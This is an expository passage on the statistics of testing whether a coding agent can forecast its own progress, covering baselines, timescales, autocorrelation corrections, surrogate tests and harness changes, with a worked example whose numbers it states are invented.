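In *Time-JEPA*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a video model with the help of sensor readings from cars, robots and people. A small network then used the model's output to forecast 46 quantities, such as speeds and joint angles, at eight points from 0.2 to 1.6 seconds ahead. A persistence baseline, which assumed that the true present values would not change, had a lower average error than the model at 0.2 and 0.4 seconds, but a higher one from 0.6 seconds onwards. A test at 0.2 seconds alone would have suggested that the model had learned nothing about how things move.

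Persistence had an unfair advantage here because it used exact readings, while the model had only video. The researchers therefore added a second baseline, which estimated the present values from the video and predicted that they would stay the same. The model beat this baseline at all eight distances. A similar problem arises if a coding agent can't see its own token count, because a baseline that repeats the latest count then has information the agent lacks. The tester can fix this by giving the agent the count.

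Neither comparison rules out damped persistence, which might also have beaten both baselines at the longer distances. The averages also combine quantities that change quickly with quantities that change slowly. In a related experiment with distances up to 1 second, the model explained 98% of the variance in a car's forward speed and about 69% in its forward acceleration. Speed changes more slowly than acceleration, so inertia could account for part of that gap. Plotting each quantity separately would help to show how much.

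The choice of baseline also affects the shape of the curve. In *PonderPounce-WM*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a robot controller to forecast how a camera's view would change over 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds, and scored it against a forecast of no change (persistence). The parts of the model trained for each distance had about 39%, 52% and 59% less error than the no-change forecast. The no-change forecast itself gets worse with distance, so the rising percentages don't mean that the model forecast the view in 2 seconds more accurately than the view in half a second.

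Damped persistence would also produce a rising curve, but for a quantity with a constant mean and variance it always removes less than half of the persistence error. The scores of 52% and 59% exceed that limit, so the robot's model probably used more than the present view and an average. In a separate analysis, removing earlier events from the model's memory of the episode lowered the 1-second score by 10 to 14 percentage points.

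### The range in which a score is informative

Suppose again that the timescale is 20 steps and the present value is the only useful information. A perfect predictor then has at least 10% less error than the persistence baseline at horizons of 5 steps or more, and at least 10% less than the base-rate baseline at horizons of up to 23 steps. A tester who wants room for at least a 10% improvement over both baselines should choose a horizon between 5 and 23 steps. The range is wider if the agent has other useful information, such as a plan.

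A forecast can also beat the base rate at a long horizon without using the present state. In *State of Mind*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) forecast the brain scans of four people watching a television series and films. Their forecast is the sum of two parts, one based on the person's recent brain activity and one on the film, so they could measure each part's contribution. The brain-activity part accounted for 95% of the forecast's variance at 1.5 seconds, 13% at 60 seconds and less than 1% after three minutes.

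At 1.5 seconds, the forecast's error was 43% lower than the error from predicting the recording's average. At 60 seconds it was still 11% lower, but by then the forecast depended mainly on the film. For a coding agent, the forecast can likewise depend mainly on the task description. To check this, the tester can ask for the same forecast from the description alone. If the error is no larger, the agent's present state added nothing at that horizon.

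### Horizons in units of the timescale

Suppose one agent's token count has a timescale of 20 steps and another's has a timescale of 4. At a horizon of 10 steps, the best forecast from the present value removes 37% of the base-rate error for the first agent and less than 1% for the second. This difference arises because 10 steps is half a timescale for the first agent and two and a half for the second, so it doesn't show that the first agent knows itself better. If the tester asks the second agent to predict 2 steps ahead instead, both horizons are half a timescale and the best forecast removes 37% of the error for each agent.

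Researchers who forecast chaotic systems already scale horizons this way, measuring them in Lyapunov times. *Is Flow Matching Just Trajectory Replay for Sequential Data?* (2026) samples each of 135 chaotic systems at 100 points per Lyapunov time and scores forecasts up to five Lyapunov times ahead. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (2026) also scales the history, and gives the forecaster about one Lyapunov time of data. Scaling the history matters for agents too, because a 40-step log covers two of the first agent's timescales and ten of the second's.

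A common score is the valid prediction time, or how long a forecast's error stays below a chosen threshold. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective is Needed to Advance Time Series Modeling* (2026) considers a result close to one Lyapunov time good and attributes results above ten to benchmarks with no noise. It also warns that the result depends heavily on the threshold. Quadrupling the threshold adds 1.4 Lyapunov times without any improvement in the forecaster, according to the usual logarithmic formula, which *Learning to Predict Chaos* (2025) also uses.

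For an agent, whose runs tend to split suddenly, the timescale from the autocorrelation or the measured divergence time is usually a better unit.

### Counting independent observations

An agent that makes a forecast at each of 1,000 steps produces 1,000 scores, but neighbouring scores are often nearly the same. If their correlation decays exponentially and is $a$ from one score to the next, $N$ scores determine an average about as precisely as

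$$N\,\frac{1-a}{1+a}$$

independent ones. With $a = 0.9$, 1,000 scores are worth about 53. A tester who treats them as independent will report a standard error that is 4.4 times too small.

The NCL function *equiv_sample_size*, used in climate research, applies this formula only when a series has at least 50 values and $a$ is positive. It uses a more complicated formula for shorter series. The tester must calculate $a$ from the numbers she is averaging. To compare a forecast with a baseline, she should use the difference between their squared errors at each step, which may be less autocorrelated than the behaviour itself.

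For a correlation between forecasts and outcomes, the product of their lag-one correlations replaces $a$. If both are 0.9, the product is 0.81, and 1,000 pairs carry about as much information as 105 independent pairs. In *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019) correlated activity in a region of one person's brain with activity in 114 regions of another person's, where any relationship should be due to chance. About 35% of the correlations were significant at the 5% level under the standard test, which doesn't correct for autocorrelation, compared with 2.6% under their corrected test.

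Resampling blocks avoids a formula. When there are many runs, each run can be a block. Jung and colleagues, for example, resampled whole episodes. If the tester ran each task several times, the task should be the block, because runs of the same task resemble each other. If there is only one long run, the tester has to cut it into blocks several timescales long. If some runs are wordy throughout, the correlation never fades within a run, so extra steps can't make up for having few runs.

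### Surrogate data

Two unrelated series can have a high correlation if both change slowly. A tester who shuffles the outcomes and correlates them with the forecasts again will underestimate how high a correlation can get by chance. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* (Yuan and Shou, 2024) explains that this happens because shuffling destroys the outcomes' autocorrelation. The real correlation then looks like stronger evidence than it is.

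With many independent runs, the tester can instead pair the forecasts from one run with the outcomes of another. Both series keep their autocorrelation, but the forecasts were made for a different run. The choice of runs determines what the comparison tests. If both runs are of the same task, the mismatched pairs still share any patterns that come from the task, so if forecasts score higher when paired with their own run's outcomes, this shows that they contain information about that particular run.

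Wei and colleagues did something similar with their brain scans. Their forecast removed 16.0% of the error over one minute when it used the right person's brain activity. It removed only 6.7% when it used another person's activity from the same moment in the film, which was less than the 9.4% it removed with no brain activity. The forecast therefore depended on that person's own state and not just on what viewers have in common at that moment.

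If there is only one long run, Yuan and Shou's method is to shift one series in time. The tester removes $r$ values from each end of the forecasts and correlates the rest with the outcomes at every shift from $-r$ to $r$. She then counts the shifts, including zero, at which the correlation is at least as high as it is at zero. If this count is $B$, she calculates

$$u = \frac{B}{r+1}$$

and treats $u$ like a p-value. In a run of 400 steps with $r = 99$, there are 199 shifts. If three of them reach the unshifted correlation, $u$ is 0.03. Dividing by 199 would give 0.015, but neighbouring shifts are too alike to count as separate trials.

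Yuan and Shou prove that the test keeps false positives at the stated rate if the shifted series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time. An agent's input token count usually grows throughout a run, so it isn't stationary unless the tester removes the trend. The shifts should also extend well beyond the series' timescale, because a series shifted by a small fraction of its timescale is almost identical to the original.

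### After a change of model, harness or serving speed

Changing the harness can have little effect on one prediction target and a large effect on another. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three coding harnesses and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard tasks, swapping the harness changed the result of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as running the original harness again. But the cost difference between the cheapest and most expensive harness was less than 10% for some models and a factor of three to four for another. A record of past successes may therefore still be useful after a harness change that makes the record of token use worthless.

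However, success rates do not always carry over from one harness to another. Qwen3.8-27B solved 8 to 9 percentage points fewer tasks in one harness than in the other two. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to a context window of about 20,000 tokens and changed only how the harness shortened old tool results and responded to stalled work. The number of tasks solved rose from 43 to 72 out of 169.

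Serving speed matters most when a task runs on a clock outside the agent. *Roboclock* (2026) tests models on robot tasks in which time keeps passing while the model generates its answer. When the provider served Gemini 4 Argon at 36 tokens per second instead of 22, the model's success rate rose from 1.0% to 8.2%. Server load can slow a model down. In *Late but Valuable* (2026), raising the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56 cut the speed of each from 39 to 18 tokens per second, and only 1.4% of the answers with long reasoning were valid and on time. An accurate forecast of success could therefore become badly wrong if the serving speed changes.

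Liu and Han cite a finding that popular harnesses release more than two versions a day, which is too often for anyone to repeat a full test after each one. *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) recommends recording the model, the harness and dataset versions, and an identifier for the computing environment. Before a tester adopts an update, she can run a small fixed set of tasks twice on the old version and once on the new. If the new results differ from the old ones by more than the two old runs differ from each other, she should measure the timescale and baselines again.

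### A complete test for the coding agent

Suppose the engineer wants to know, partway through a job, how well her agent's program will turn out. All the numbers in this example are invented. She measures success by the percentage of tests the program passes in a set the agent never sees. After every tool call, a script outside the agent's environment copies the program and runs the tests on the copy. After the 20th call, she asks for forecasts of this percentage at three horizons: one call later, 20 calls later, and at the end of the task. If a run ends before one of these points, she uses its last measured percentage.

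She first runs a pilot of 60 tasks, five times each. After she subtracts the average at each call, the autocorrelation falls to 37% at a lag of 40 calls, so the timescale is 40 calls. Runs usually continue for about 60 calls after the 20th. The three horizons of 1, 20 and about 60 calls are therefore 0.025, 0.5 and about 1.5 timescales. She also uses the pilot to calculate the base rates and to fit a straight line that predicts later percentages from the present one, which serves as damped persistence.

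For the main test she uses 120 new tasks. The agent works on each task up to the 20th call, and she saves its state. Eight copies then continue from that state to the end, with the runs spread over several days, which gives her 960 outcomes. Another copy makes the forecasts, using no tools and at most 200 tokens of reasoning. The copies that continue the task don't see these forecasts. She tells the forecasting copy the current percentage, so it has the same information as the persistence baseline.

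She adds two controls. One copy gets the same log and questions but is told the log comes from a different agent. A second model also gets the log, the current percentage and the questions. She asks the questions at only one point in each run, because forecasts from neighbouring calls would share most of their errors at the longer horizons.

The table gives the mean squared errors, in squared percentage points.

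| Forecast | After the next call | After 20 more calls | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 31 | 717 | 2,027 |
| Base rate | 625 | 625 | 400 |
| Damped persistence | 31 | 395 | 380 |
| Agent | 33 | 340 | 370 |
| Agent, told the log is another's | 33 | 345 | 372 |
| Second model | 33 | 355 | 350 |
| Perfect predictor | 28 | 250 | 280 |

The next call leaves almost nothing to measure, although the agent's forecasts look best at that horizon. They are typically off by less than 6 percentage points, correlate with the outcomes at about 0.97, and remove 95% of the base-rate error. But persistence does slightly better, because most calls read a file or run a command without changing the program, so the percentage rarely moves. Even a perfect predictor would remove only about 10% of the persistence error.

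A surrogate test confirms this. The engineer randomly swaps the agent's forecasts between tasks with similar present percentages and scores them again, 999 times. Swapping whole tasks is valid because the tasks are independent. At the next call, the average error rises only from 33 to 34, so the forecasts contained almost no information beyond the present percentage.

After 20 more calls, the agent's typical error is about 18 points, three times as large, but this result is more informative. A perfect predictor would remove 37% of the error of damped persistence, and the agent removes 14%. The agent's error is 55 lower than that of damped persistence, with a 95% interval of 20 to 90 from resampling whole tasks. Swapping the forecasts raises the average error from 340 to 440, and none of the 999 swaps gives an error as low as 340, so the p-value is 0.001.

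The agent can therefore predict something about the next 20 calls that can't be inferred from the present percentage. Nothing suggests that this ability comes from self-knowledge. Its forecasts are about as good when it believes the log is another agent's, and its lead of 15 over the second model has an interval from −10 to 40. She can use the forecasts to decide which jobs to inspect, but another model's forecasts might work just as well.

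At the end of the task, the agent's error is only 10 below that of damped persistence, with an interval from −25 to 45. The agent had room to do better, because a perfect predictor's error would be 280 below. A gap of 280 means that the task and the first 20 calls determine 30% of the variance in the final percentage. That share is realistic, since *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found that the task explained 32% of the variance in whether coding agents succeeded.

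The agent's advantage over damped persistence shrinks between the two longer horizons because damped persistence improves, not because the agent's forecasts get worse. The agent's squared error exceeds the perfect predictor's by 90 at both horizons, so its forecasts are typically 9.5 points from the average outcome of the eight copies. Damped persistence is typically 12 points from that average after 20 more calls and 10 points at the end.

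A month later, an update makes the harness summarise old history sooner. The engineer reruns 30 of the pilot tasks and finds that the timescale has fallen from 40 calls to 25. A horizon of 20 calls is now 0.8 timescales instead of 0.5, so a lower score at 20 calls wouldn't show that the agent had become worse at predicting itself. To compare the agent with its old version, she asks it to predict 12 or 13 calls ahead, which is half the new timescale, and remeasures the baselines and the perfect predictor's error at that distance.
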